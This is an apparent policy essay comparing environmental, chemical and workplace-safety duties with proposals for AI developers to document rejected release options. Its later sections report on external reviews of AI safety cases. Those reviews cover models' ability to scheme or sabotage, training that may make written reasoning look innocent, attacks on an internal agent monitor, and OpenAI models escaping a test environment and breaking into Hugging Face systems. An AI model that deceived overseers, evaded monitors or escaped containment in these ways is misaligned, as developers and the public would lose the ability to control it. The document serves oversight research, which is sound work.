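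Pyramid at first told regulators that a mall on the dry site would fail, not that the site was unavailable. It cited thin traffic, poor road access, doubtful department stores and hostile neighbours. A consultant for the Corps's regional office found that either site could work, though the area could support only one mall. The regional office recommended refusing the permit, but a general at headquarters overruled it. He thought Pyramid's plan to create new wetlands in a gravel pit would make up for most of the damage, and he noted that another developer now had an option on the dry site. The EPA vetoed the permit in 1986.

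Two of the three judges upheld the veto. They agreed with the EPA that an alternative site counts if it was available when the developer entered the market. If only the date of the application counted, a developer could ignore a dry site, wait for somebody else to buy it and then truthfully report that it was unavailable. The rule also protects developers, because a site that comes up for sale after they have chosen their land does not count against them.

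The presumption strongly affected the outcome. When the EPA asked for details of Pyramid's search, the company first refused and later said that further information "simply does not exist". The EPA concluded that Pyramid had never checked whether the North Attleboro site was available. The judges added that even in September 1983 Pyramid could have tried to buy the rival's options.

Judge George Pratt dissented, arguing that the law protects land and should not depend on a particular developer's history. Under the majority's rule, a developer who started looking after the dry site was gone could get a permit to fill the same swamp. He also asked whether a developer "enters the market" when it first thinks of a mall, when it sends staff to look, or when it makes an offer. He would have judged the alternatives by the facts on the day of the decision.

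Pratt was right that the rule might only delay the loss of the swamp. But his own rule would reward developers for letting their alternatives lapse, and developers control when they apply. Pyramid's later conduct also casts doubt on its claim that the North Attleboro site was unworkable. In 1986 newspapers reported that it planned to build a mall there in a joint venture with its rival, though the agreement was still a draft.

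### Dangerous chemicals in Europe

The European Union puts a similar burden on companies that want to keep using the most dangerous chemicals. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, officials can list substances for reasons such as that they may cause cancer or damage fertility. After a set date, nobody may sell or use a listed substance without an authorisation. Two expert committees advise on each application, the European Commission drafts a decision, and a committee of member states votes on it.

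An applicant can obtain authorisation by showing that the risk is adequately controlled, even if a safer alternative exists. Otherwise it has to show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. The European Commission (2024) defines a suitable alternative as one that is safer, available, and technically and economically feasible.

The leading dispute was about two lead pigments, a yellow and a red, that manufacturers put in paint for bridges, cranes, warning signs and road markings. DCC Maastricht applied to sell them for six uses. One member state had banned this kind of pigment in road markings 20 years earlier, which suggests that roads can do without it. The Commission still authorised all six uses in 2016, on condition that customers used the pigments only where nothing else would perform as they needed. Customers had until mid-2017 to submit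 evidence of that need.

Sweden sued, and in 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the authorisation (case T-837/16). The European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020) quotes the central passage, under which an applicant has not met its burden of proof and cannot have an authorisation if "there remain uncertainties" about whether alternatives are available. The court made an exception for cases where suitable alternatives exist in general but the applicant cannot feasibly use them. The applicant may then still get an authorisation by submitting a substitution plan, which commits it to a timetable for switching.

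The Commission appealed, arguing that no scientific assessment is free of uncertainty. In *Commission v Sweden* (C-389/19 P, 2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union answered that the applicant did not need absolute certainty. The Commission could accept negligible doubts after a detailed examination based on enough reliable information, but it could not authorise a use first and collect the evidence about alternatives afterwards. The condition on customers also did not limit anything, because it only repeated the legal test.

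The Commission also argued that it had treated alternatives as unsuitable if they performed any worse than the lead pigments, and that none met that standard. The judges replied that such a standard would be unlawful because the law aims to replace dangerous substances and the standard would tend to prevent that. If an applicant may insist on exactly the same brightness, durability and heat resistance, "suitable" just describes its own product.

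In *Parliament v Commission* (C-144/21), decided in 2023, the Court of Justice annulled much of an authorisation for chromium trioxide, a chemical used in chrome plating and other surface treatments. The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025) explains that applicants must now describe each use precisely enough for a meaningful comparison, and justify the function and level of performance they need. If they say that customers would reject a substitute, they need strong evidence. The Commission warns them against phrases such as "various items" and "for demanding sectors". If one application covered both aircraft parts and door handles, a substitute that failed on the aircraft parts could seem unsuitable for the whole category, even though it would work well on door handles.

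### As low as reasonably practicable

British law applies a more general duty to employers. In Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), a miner died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held the coal board liable because it had not proved that making the roadway secure was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith explained that, before any accident happens, the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avoid it, in money, time or trouble. The owner may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

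Parliament extended the principle to employers generally in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. In a prosecution, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Engineers describe the aim as reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people. A second shut-off system would reduce that chance by 90% over the plant's remaining 25 years. The expected number of deaths avoided is

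20 × 0.0001 × 0.9 × 25 = 0.045.

If the company values each prevented death at £2 million, roughly the figure British officials use, the system is worth £90,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it at any higher price. Gross disproportion requires a multiplier, but neither Asquith nor the Act set one. With a factor of three, the company must pay up to £270,000, and with a factor of ten, up to £900,000. Under either factor, it would have to install a £200,000 system and could refuse a £2 million one, but it would have to install a £600,000 system only if the factor were ten.

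This duty brings rejected options into a conventional safety case. A company that claims its risk is as low as reasonably practicable has to consider what else it could do and show why each omitted precaution would cost too much for the safety gained. The second shut-off system then belongs in the argument, and a reviewer who asks why the plant doesn't have one challenges the top-level claim. That question would not arise with the fixed threshold in Buhl and colleagues' AI sketch.

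The timing of the comparison matters as much as it did at Sweedens Swamp. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize safety cases for AI because they mostly justify a finished model, whereas engineers in older industries start the safety case at the beginning of development. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not because they pass their final tests. An AI developer could, for example, change how it trains a model to limit its knowledge of chemical or biological weapons. This might cost little early on, but once the model exists it could mean repeating an expensive training run, and the precaution might then look grossly disproportionate.

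### How these duties work in practice

REACH has the strictest wording of these rules, but until recently it rarely stopped anyone. By March 2019 the Commission had approved every application, according to a campaigners' article reposted by EVISA (2019). In its June 2025 *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, examined why the Commission's decisions took so long. The Commission has three months to draft a decision after receiving the experts' opinions, but took 14.5 months on average.

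A company that applied on time can keep using the chemical while it waits, so a slow decision can benefit it as much as a favourable one. The Ombudsman could not rule out that some companies submitted incomplete applications to take advantage of this. The experts' initial check covered only whether, in the Commission's words, "all the boxes have been ticked", and their final opinions were almost always positive.

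The Commission blamed the delays mainly on a flood of applications, disagreements among member states and the work of applying the new court rulings. It also feared lawsuits if it refused companies that its experts had supported. It said it had become stricter and listed several refusals it had proposed, including one for DCC's pigments. Sweden's lawsuit therefore seems to have affected decisions as well as documentation. But when the Commission found inadequate analyses of alternatives in 12 pending applications after the chromium ruling, it asked for more information instead of refusing them. This was arguably fair to companies that had applied under looser rules, but it also let those entitled to continue while they waited do so for longer.

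A successful court challenge can leave a substance less restricted than before. Annulling DCC's authorisation for its pigments made its application pending again, which allowed sales to continue without the authorisation's annual limits of 2,100 and 900 tonnes, although the General Court had believed annulment would take the pigments off the market. So the Court of Justice had to keep the unlawful authorisation in force until the Commission made a new decision. In the chromium case, the Court of Justice gave the Commission one year, and the Commission missed the deadline. From April 2024, the companies could keep using chromium trioxide without the annulled authorisation's conditions.

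Many cases still depend on how the use is defined. In April 2026 the European Commission (2026) found no suitable alternative and authorised a French company to use chromium trioxide until July 2030 as a step in metal-coating small plastic items for the cosmetics sector. There may well be no alternative for the coating process, but a bottle cap works without a metallic finish. Whether plain plastic counts as an alternative depends on whether the applicant needs that finish. The Toledo airport case raised the same problem of definition.

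The Commission told the Ombudsman that the system had proved too burdensome and that it was now more cautious about adding substances to the list. It increasingly prefers restrictions, which limit a chemical's use without requiring a separate application from each company. In April 2026 it also abandoned its plans for a full revision of the law (National Law Review, *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH*, 2026).

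Evidence on the wetlands test is older and mixed. When the Second Circuit decided the Sweedens Swamp case, the Corps handled about 11,000 permit applications a year, and the EPA had vetoed only five permits in total. The small number of vetoes doesn't show that the test had little effect, because the Corps can refuse permits itself and developers may avoid wetlands because they expect a refusal. However, *Bersani v. EPA*, a case comment from the time, says that the destruction of wetlands "continues unabated" despite the law. Applicants can also overcome the presumptions. In a case about a Hartz Mountain development, the court accepted the Corps's finding that no less damaging practicable alternative existed (Environmental Law Reporter, 1984).

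These figures don't allow a fair comparison with NEPA, because the laws cover different projects and nobody knows what applicants would have built without them. The clearest advantage of a duty to choose is that a court can enforce it even when the analysis is honest, if the safer option is plainly workable. Under NEPA, the Forest Service could admit that the ski resort would harm the mule deer and still approve it, whereas a duty to choose would have stopped Pyramid from filling the swamp if it had admitted that the dry site was workable.

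### Could an AI developer meet such a duty?

The usual objection is that nobody can estimate AI risks well enough, and the British calculation shows how serious that objection is. In the earlier example, three months of vetted access cut the annual risk of an event that kills 1,000 people from eight in a hundred million to one in a hundred million. That avoids 0.00007 expected deaths, worth £140 at £2 million per death. Even with a factor of ten, the company could reject vetted access if it cost more than £1,400, and it would certainly cost more than that.

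Now suppose the true risk is eight in ten thousand, the event would kill a million people, and vetted access again removes seven-eighths of the risk. The expected number of deaths avoided is 700, worth £1.4 billion at £2 million per death, before any multiplier. The two answers differ by a factor of ten million. Developers often describe such risks only in words such as "low", which can't be used in this calculation.

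Putting the burden of proof on the developer, as REACH does, means the developer loses when the numbers are missing. But a rule that counts every serious doubt against the developer might prevent it from ever releasing a frontier model, because some serious doubt will nearly always remain. Supporters of a pause might welcome that, but the rule would be a ban in practice, and its supporters should defend it as one. The rule would also ignore any harm from withholding the model, such as leaving software flaws unfixed.

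The wetlands test suggests a more workable approach because it doesn't require anyone to calculate the value of a wetland. It presumes that building elsewhere does less harm and leaves the property developer to argue about cost, technology and logistics. A similar rule for AI could presume that vetted access is safer than general release of the same model, because fewer people could misuse it. The AI developer would then have to show that vetted access was impracticable or, for that particular model, not safer. It should know better than anyone else how much revenue it would lose and how many staff it would need to vet users.

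A rough calculation can still help. Suppose vetted access would cost £50 million. With a factor of ten, the developer must accept that cost if the restriction is worth at least £5 million, or 2.5 expected deaths. The restriction would meet that threshold if it reduced the probability of an event that kills 1,000 people by at least 1 in 400, or of one that kills a million by at least 1 in 400,000. Experts who cannot agree on the size of the risk may still agree on whether the restriction would reduce it by that much.

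The presumption would be less reliable where the stricter option leaves some risks in place or creates new ones, as delaying a release or limiting a model to internal use can. Ranking such options still requires the same uncertain forecasts.

Developers would also try to define "practicable" to fit their own plans, as chemical companies did with "suitable". The Court of Justice's answer about the pigments applies here too. A safer option will usually be worse in some respect, so a duty to choose it means little if any drawback disqualifies it. A company could also sign contracts that promise general access and then argue that a staged release has become too expensive. The rule from Sweedens Swamp would defeat that excuse, because what matters under it is what was practicable when the company began planning the release.

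Under REACH, the regulator's delays suited applicants because most of the chemicals were already in use. Delays would hurt AI developers, because a new model would stay off the market until the regulator decided. *Practicable Alternatives for Wetlands Development Under the Clean Water Act* reports that a wetlands permit can take a year or more, and rivals could overtake a model during a wait that long. Developers would press hard for quick approvals, and an overworked regulator would be tempted to do what the Commission did with the lead pigments, approving the release first and asking for the evidence later.

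## Who could check an AI developer's account of its options?

A duty to compare release options, or to choose the safest workable one, achieves little unless someone who isn't trying to launch the model can check the developer's account. Under NEPA, that person is usually an opponent of the project who has a lawyer. The landowners who challenged the Sugar Creek dam had a published study, a right to sue and a judge who could cancel the permit, though they had no special access to the Corps of Engineers. Anyone who doubts an AI developer's account of its options has much weaker means of challenging it.

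### What makes environmental review enforceable

| What opponents of a federal project have | What critics of an AI release have |
|---|---|
| A public agency that makes the decision and must justify it | A private company that normally needs nobody's permission to launch |
| A record of what the agency knew when it decided | Whatever the company wrote down, which European regulators can request but the public can't |
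| A chance to comment before the decision | No general right to comment |
| A right to sue, if the project would harm them personally | Duties that mostly only regulators can enforce |
| A judge who can send the decision back or block it | A judge only if a regulator goes to court or somebody sues after an injury |

The public decision-maker matters most, because the other protections follow from it. Selbst pointed out in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that NEPA has always covered private projects, but only those that need federal money or approval. Kaiser's landfill needed public land, and Buckeye's wind farm needed a federal permit because it could harm protected bats. A company can generally launch a frontier model in the United States without federal money or approval, so opponents have no federal decision to challenge.

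The right to sue would be hard to copy from environmental law to AI. Federal courts hear only people who can show a concrete injury of their own. A farmer whose field will disappear under a reservoir can easily show one. Somebody who fears that a new model will help a stranger build a weapon shares that fear with everyone else, and the injury may never happen. Congress could let people sue when a developer leaves a release option out of its analysis, but many of those lawsuits might still fail for lack of a concrete injury.

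A company's records can still reach a court after an accident, when victims sue and demand documents. That prospect discourages candour. If a developer writes that limiting access to vetted users would be much safer and then rejects that option, the victims' lawyers will use the passage against it. An environmental agency has a different incentive, because it is more likely to lose in court if it leaves out a serious alternative.

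### What earlier comparisons concluded

Selbst studied algorithmic impact assessments, in which the developer of a software system describes, before anyone uses it, the harm it might do. The assessments are meant to make developers think about harm while they can still change the design, and to leave documents from which regulators and the public can learn.

Proposals based on NEPA use open-ended questions and require an account of rejected alternatives. European data protection law requires a similarly broad study, but only of the chosen project, and a company need not publish it. Canada gives its government departments a questionnaire of about 60 questions, mostly multiple choice, and calculates a risk score. Selbst preferred open-ended questions because a questionnaire can cover only problems that its writers already know about.

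Selbst concluded that enforcement alone would not achieve the first aim, because staff would write with profits and lawsuits in mind. The second aim needs only partial compliance, since regulators can learn a lot from imperfect documents. This probably doesn't hold for rejected options, because a company that complies partially chooses what to leave out, and a safer option it turned down is an obvious thing to omit.

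In the same year, the research institute Data & Society published *Assembling Accountability*, by Moss and colleagues. The paper found no agreement among existing proposals on how to put the parts of an assessment together. It identified ten parts, including the assessors, public access, consultation and redress. It also argued that writing an assessment doesn't make a company accountable unless an outside forum can judge it and impose consequences.

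Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, were harsher about environmental statements, which they thought had turned into justifications for projects. But they valued the rule that agencies had to answer every comment, because it opened up decisions that officials had previously made in private. They concluded that AI documentation had inherited the weaknesses of environmental statements without their strengths. One of their examples is a filing to the Chinese authorities about the trending-topics list on Weibo, a social network. Two scholars found it so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed the filing's contents.

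Mehta and colleagues wanted developers to keep updating their documents as user feedback came in. This would help with a system that changes every month, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to reject a bad explanation.

### Six reviewers and a published safety case

Outsiders have since begun to review frontier developers' safety arguments. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review organised through Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce. In the published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They worked from published documents, except that DeepMind clarified its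 main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns, so that the group wouldn't just follow whoever spoke first. They then checked the argument's scope and logic and independently worked out how the model might cause harm. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, listed reasons it might fail, and criticised the other's list. They also looked for counter-examples. To challenge the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, they cited the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024.

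The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify deployment. One challenged the use of test results, another the reliance on human oversight, and the third the focus on the model rather than the company's processes. A counter-case is harder to dismiss than a list of objections because its writer has to connect the doubts to evidence and to the deployment decision.

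Much of the work consisted of filling gaps in what DeepMind had published. The reviewers could not establish:

- whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research;
- what counted as "severe harm", so they chose their own thresholds, such as losses above $1 billion from a single incident;
- whether the case covered the bare model or also its tools, memory and safeguards;
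- whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees;
- how long the case would remain valid;
- what analysis of hazards lay behind it.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some of these documents may exist inside the company. With closer contact, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing material. They also praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, and regarded the gaps as typical of the field. But the first gap is serious for anyone interested in rejected options, because outsiders who don't know whether a document informed a decision cannot ask what else the decision-makers considered.

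### What changed when METR reviewed Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had much better access when it reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments. It read unpublished material and questioned staff in a shared chat channel. The first two assessments covered sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The third covered the automation of research.

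| Review | METR's view of Anthropic's conclusion | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that the risk was very low | Open issues fell from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 and 3, some of them new |
| March 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though several supporting claims were weak | After Anthropic's revisions, METR dropped 6 minor and 2 significant issues |
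| May 2026, on Opus 4.6 and automated research | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate | METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of a staff survey |

The most useful discovery described in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came from a checklist of assumptions on which Anthropic's argument depended. METR asked the company to confirm them, including the assumption that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

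METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. It managed to interview only one, and noticed no substantial inconsistency. Such interviews are one of the few ways an outsider can learn about an option that was never recorded in a formal document.

The survey in the third review shows how a summary can hide disagreement. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It contacted the five who gave an answer other than "unlikely", then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question again, which METR (2026) treated as a significant issue.

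METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also criticises the questionnaire. The lowest answer was a probability below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at zero. A heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

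These reviews improved Anthropic's documents but came too late to affect the launches. Opus 4.6 had been on sale for weeks when METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) appeared, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without those weeks of use free of major incidents. That record is reasonable evidence about the risk, but not about whether Anthropic had good reasons to launch at the time, and an American court would normally exclude it because it came after the decision.

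METR suggested other safeguards, such as increasing the share of activity that Anthropic monitored in its coding tool, Claude Code, from 10% to nearly 100%. But its task was to assess the risk of the release Anthropic had chosen, not to ask whether a slower or narrower one would have been safer.

### Working inside the company

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, usually in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early examples. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, whose models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the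 systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The OpenAI visit shows that working on site doesn't guarantee access. The evaluators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host embedded assessments. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators whatever they ask for unless there is a specific reason to refuse, which the developer should explain. Their paper focuses on how companies use AI internally, but evaluators with that access could also see which launch plans the staff had discussed.

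### Secrets, dangerous details and speed

METR's work suggests that commercial secrecy is a manageable problem. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its March 2026 report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read them all and agreed that publishing them would do the company some harm and add little to what the public knew about the risk. It thought that one passage could have been partly published, and that one passage removed as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property.

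In exchange for this access, METR gave Anthropic some control over what it could publish. Anthropic checked METR's reviews for confidential material and could have vetoed publication of the 2026 reviews. It didn't, and a veto would have attracted attention because Anthropic had let METR tell the public that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact reviews but not veto them.

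An account of rejected options may be more sensitive than an account of risk. It might reveal a launch date to competitors or a weakness to attackers. Suppose a developer considers giving the public access to a model with its hacking skills blocked, but rejects this option because a particular kind of request defeats the block. An honest explanation of that decision would also tell readers how to misuse the model.

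Environmental law has protected dangerous information by giving up judicial review. In Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii (1981), opponents wanted an environmental impact statement for a Navy base capable of storing nuclear weapons. The Navy would not confirm whether it planned to store any there. The Supreme Court held that the Navy didn't have to publish a statement that would reveal this, and that courts could not review whether it had complied with NEPA. The Navy might still have had to write a study for internal use, but opponents could not challenge it in court.

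Slow review is a harder problem than secrecy. Barrett and colleagues needed three months for a single round of comments. METR began its review of the section on automated research on 6 March 2026 and published it on 8 May. Between those dates, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review didn't cover. If a developer launches a model every two months and each review takes two months, every review will describe the previous model by the time it is published.

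Updates released without a new model name also make a developer's account harder to check. Mehta and colleagues give the example of BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that combined several models and safety filters. Changing one filter could alter the behaviour of the whole system even if the documents about each model remained accurate. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with public reports at least every three months. Evaluators who already know the systems can work faster, but they may also grow used to practices that would have alarmed them at first.

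### When the writer and the checker expect the same answer

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that the aircraft's safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems had drawn up for the Ministry of Defence, should have identified the danger. But the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about thirty years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards open.

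The project also had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project formally had a writer, a customer and an outside checker, but all three expected the same answer and none looked hard for a different one.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they harm their users' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone who has to argue that a model is safe will tend to notice the evidence that helps and explain away the rest.

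Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has described a badly done safety case, which safety engineers call "paper safety". They say a good safety case gathers evidence about hazards throughout development, so it already does what he wants. They accept that his criticism fits much of the current work on AI.

The Nimrod case partly supports both sides. BAE wrote the safety case decades after designing the aircraft, when the document could do little except defend the design, which is the practice that Feakins and colleagues reject. But the Ministry of Defence had established safety procedures and an adviser, and they didn't prevent the failure. Starting earlier makes it easier to act on bad news, but it doesn't make people who want to launch more willing to look for it.

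Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. Barrett and colleagues kept the name but tried something similar, beginning with an attempt to show that the model was unsafe to deploy.

The same bias would affect an account of rejected options. A writer who has just argued for general release will probably give more space to the drawbacks of vetted access than to its advantages, even if each statement is accurate.

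### Who can see the options, and who can act?

| Possible checker | Access | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Receives the Model Report, and can demand documents and test the model | Separate from the company | Can restrict or recall a model and impose fines |
| State authorities | Public frameworks and incident reports, and more if they investigate | Separate from the company | Can sue for penalties |
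| Outside evaluators | Anything from public documents to a desk in the office, as the company allows | Often need the company's money or its next invitation | Can publish criticism, sometimes only with permission |
| Boards and trusts | Can ask for almost anything | Part of the company's own structure | Can withhold approval or replace executives |
| Employees | May have been in the room | Depend on the company for pay and promotion | Can object and report |

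The AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. But the company has normally chosen among its options by the time the office receives its report.

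The European Code of Practice also requires qualified outside evaluators to test models, with some exceptions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how such evaluators should work, what they should cover, or how companies should disclose and act on their results. Two companies could therefore both report an "independent evaluation" even if they gave their evaluators very different access.

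California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, and lets the state's Attorney General seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company might break that rule by publishing an invented reason for rejecting a safer release, but it probably wouldn't by publishing nothing about that release. The rule therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend silence.

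The yearly outside audit in Illinois checks compliance with the law's requirements, according to Charnock and colleagues. Those requirements don't appear to include comparing release options, so an auditor could find full compliance at a company that never compared its own.

Paying an evaluator creates a conflict of interest. Selbst warned that professional assessors would depend financially on the companies they assess and would want a reputation for being easy to work with. An unpaid evaluator can face similar pressure, because a company that dislikes a review can invite someone else next time. Charnock and colleagues propose letting evaluators keep editorial control and take serious concerns to the board. If the company still did nothing, particularly serious concerns would eventually go to a government body.

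Anthropic's version of a board-level check is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. GovAI explains that version 3.0 of the company's scaling policy required outside review only if a model was "highly capable", a very high bar, and the company judged its own report to be heavily redacted. Version 3.2, of April 2026, let the trust request a review and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). The blogger thezvi noted that the trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 Risk Report and recommended that it do so next time. If the trust never uses this power, it has to rely on the account that the company's managers give it.

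Employees are the most likely to know if someone proposed a safer option and was overruled. Anthropic gives its staff an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its safety commitments. METR asked whether anyone had complained about the 2025 sabotage report or the documents behind it, and Anthropic said it had received no reports of breaches related to sabotage. That answer is reassuring only if employees trust the channel and know what would count as a breach.

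California protects some whistleblowers who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on the product team who had proposed three months of vetted access might not be covered. Even a member of the safety team might not be protected for reporting that a release document left out a colleague's proposal, because such an omission is usually neither illegal nor a catastrophic danger in itself.

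## What would a record of rejected options for an AI release contain?

An engineer whose proposal for three months of vetted access was rejected should be able to find it fairly described in the document her company's leaders read before deciding. A usable record could borrow from court rulings on environmental reviews, government guidance on public spending, and research on how scientists commit to a plan.

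A hypothetical example shows how the parts could fit together. A company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and must decide how to release it. The numbers, dates and test results are invented.

### A purpose and five options

The company first writes down its purpose: "Let people who need help with software work use the model, without adding much to the risk of serious cyberattacks." This wording leaves several options open because it doesn't specify general release or a launch date. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), which officials must follow when they propose significant public spending, similarly recommends stating objectives as outcomes rather than outputs, because there is often more than one way to reach an outcome.

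It also recommends a shortlist of about five options that give decision-makers "genuine choices". Officials must keep business as usual on the shortlist as a benchmark, even if it fails the objectives, and must explain why they dropped other options. But they must drop any other option that fails the objectives, so a narrow objective could still exclude reasonable alternatives, as Kaiser's four purposes did at Eagle Mountain.

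The company's product team lists four options. A security engineer from outside the team adds staged access.

| Option | Chance of a serious attack in the first year | Value in the first year | Delay for most users |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 1–8%, best estimate 3% | £360 million | None |
| Staged access: vetted users for three months, then everyone | 0.5–4%, best estimate 1.5% | £330 million | Three months |
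| General release with hacking skills blocked | 0.3–6%, best estimate 1.5% | £300 million | One month |
| Delay until a better misuse monitor is ready | 0.3–3%, best estimate 1% | £240 million | Four months |
| No release | None from outside users | None | Indefinite |

A "serious attack" here is one that costs its victims £1 billion and would not have happened without this model. The company separately records the chance of any attack that costly that uses the model, including attacks that a rival's model would have made possible anyway. It records both because the total risk could be high even if the risk added by this model is low.

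The value column combines the benefits to users and to the company, which total £30 million a month under general release. Staged access gives up a third of that for three months, but it halves the risk because software makers can use the time to fix flaws before attackers get the model. The company counts the victims' losses in full, although it would probably not have to pay most of them.

"No release" covers only outside users. If the company goes on using the model internally, that decision needs its own record.

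### How close was the decision?

The company compares the options by multiplying each option's chance of an attack by the attack's £1 billion cost, then subtracting that from the option's value. At the best estimates, general release is worth £330 million (£360 million minus £30 million) and staged access is worth £315 million (£330 million minus £15 million). General release is worth £15 million more, but that doesn't show how easily the ranking could change.

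A switching value does. It is the point an estimate must reach before a rejected option becomes as good as the chosen one. Let *p* be the chance of a serious attack after general release, so that staged access carries half that chance. In millions of pounds, the two options are equal when

360 − 1,000*p* = 330 − 500*p*,

which gives *p* = 0.06. If the risk of general release is above 6%, staged access is better. The company's own range runs from 1% to 8%, so its table does not justify rejecting staged access. It also has to explain why it believes the risk is below 6%.

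Comparing general release with no release gives 360 − 1,000*p* = 0, so the switching value is 36%, more than four times the top of the company's range. If the company had listed only these two options, general release would have looked far better. The table should still include no release as a baseline, but it also needs other alternatives to general release.

A writer can also turn a serious rival into a decoy by exaggerating it. Suppose the company had defined staged access as a full year of vetted users only. Its value would fall to £240 million, and its risk might fall to a quarter of that of general release. The switching value would then be 16%, twice the top of the range. The option would still be called "staged access" and every figure could be accurate, but the close rival would be missing, much as the middle option was in the Ohio wind farm study. A reviewer who sees only switching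 values far from the range should ask about milder versions of the rejected options. Sometimes there won't be a good one, because the company's choice really is much better than the rest.

Critics will say these figures are invented precision, since nobody can tell a 3% risk from a 0.3% one. When Barrett and colleagues weighed the evidence in DeepMind's safety case, they reported their judgements in words, partly because probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. *The Green Book* warns that estimated probabilities can create "spurious accuracy" and that ordinary ranges often miss rare, extreme outcomes.

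A switching value reduces this problem, because experts only have to judge whether the risk is above or below 6%. But the 6% depends on other guesses, including the cost of an attack. If the risk of general release is 3%, staged access is the better option when an attack would cost more than £2 billion. That cost is plausible, because the CrowdStrike outage, which was an accident, cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

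The company should therefore calculate a switching value for each guess that could change its choice. For some dangers, such as a model secretly working against its developers, experts may be unable to say even whether the risk is above or below that value. The company should then give its reasons in words and admit that it could not choose based on the numbers alone.

### A list with a date on it

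The company sets its list of options on 2 March, before it announces a launch date or promises general access to any customer. Either commitment could make the other options look impracticable, as NOAA's agreement with the Makah did. After that, the company logs every change and keeps the old figures visible. On 19 March, for example, its testers find a type of request that bypasses the block on hacking skills, so the company raises the top of that option's risk range from 3% to 6%.

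Developers that sign the European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must already keep a log of this kind for their risk reports. When they update a Model Report, they must record how and why it changed, with a version number and a date.

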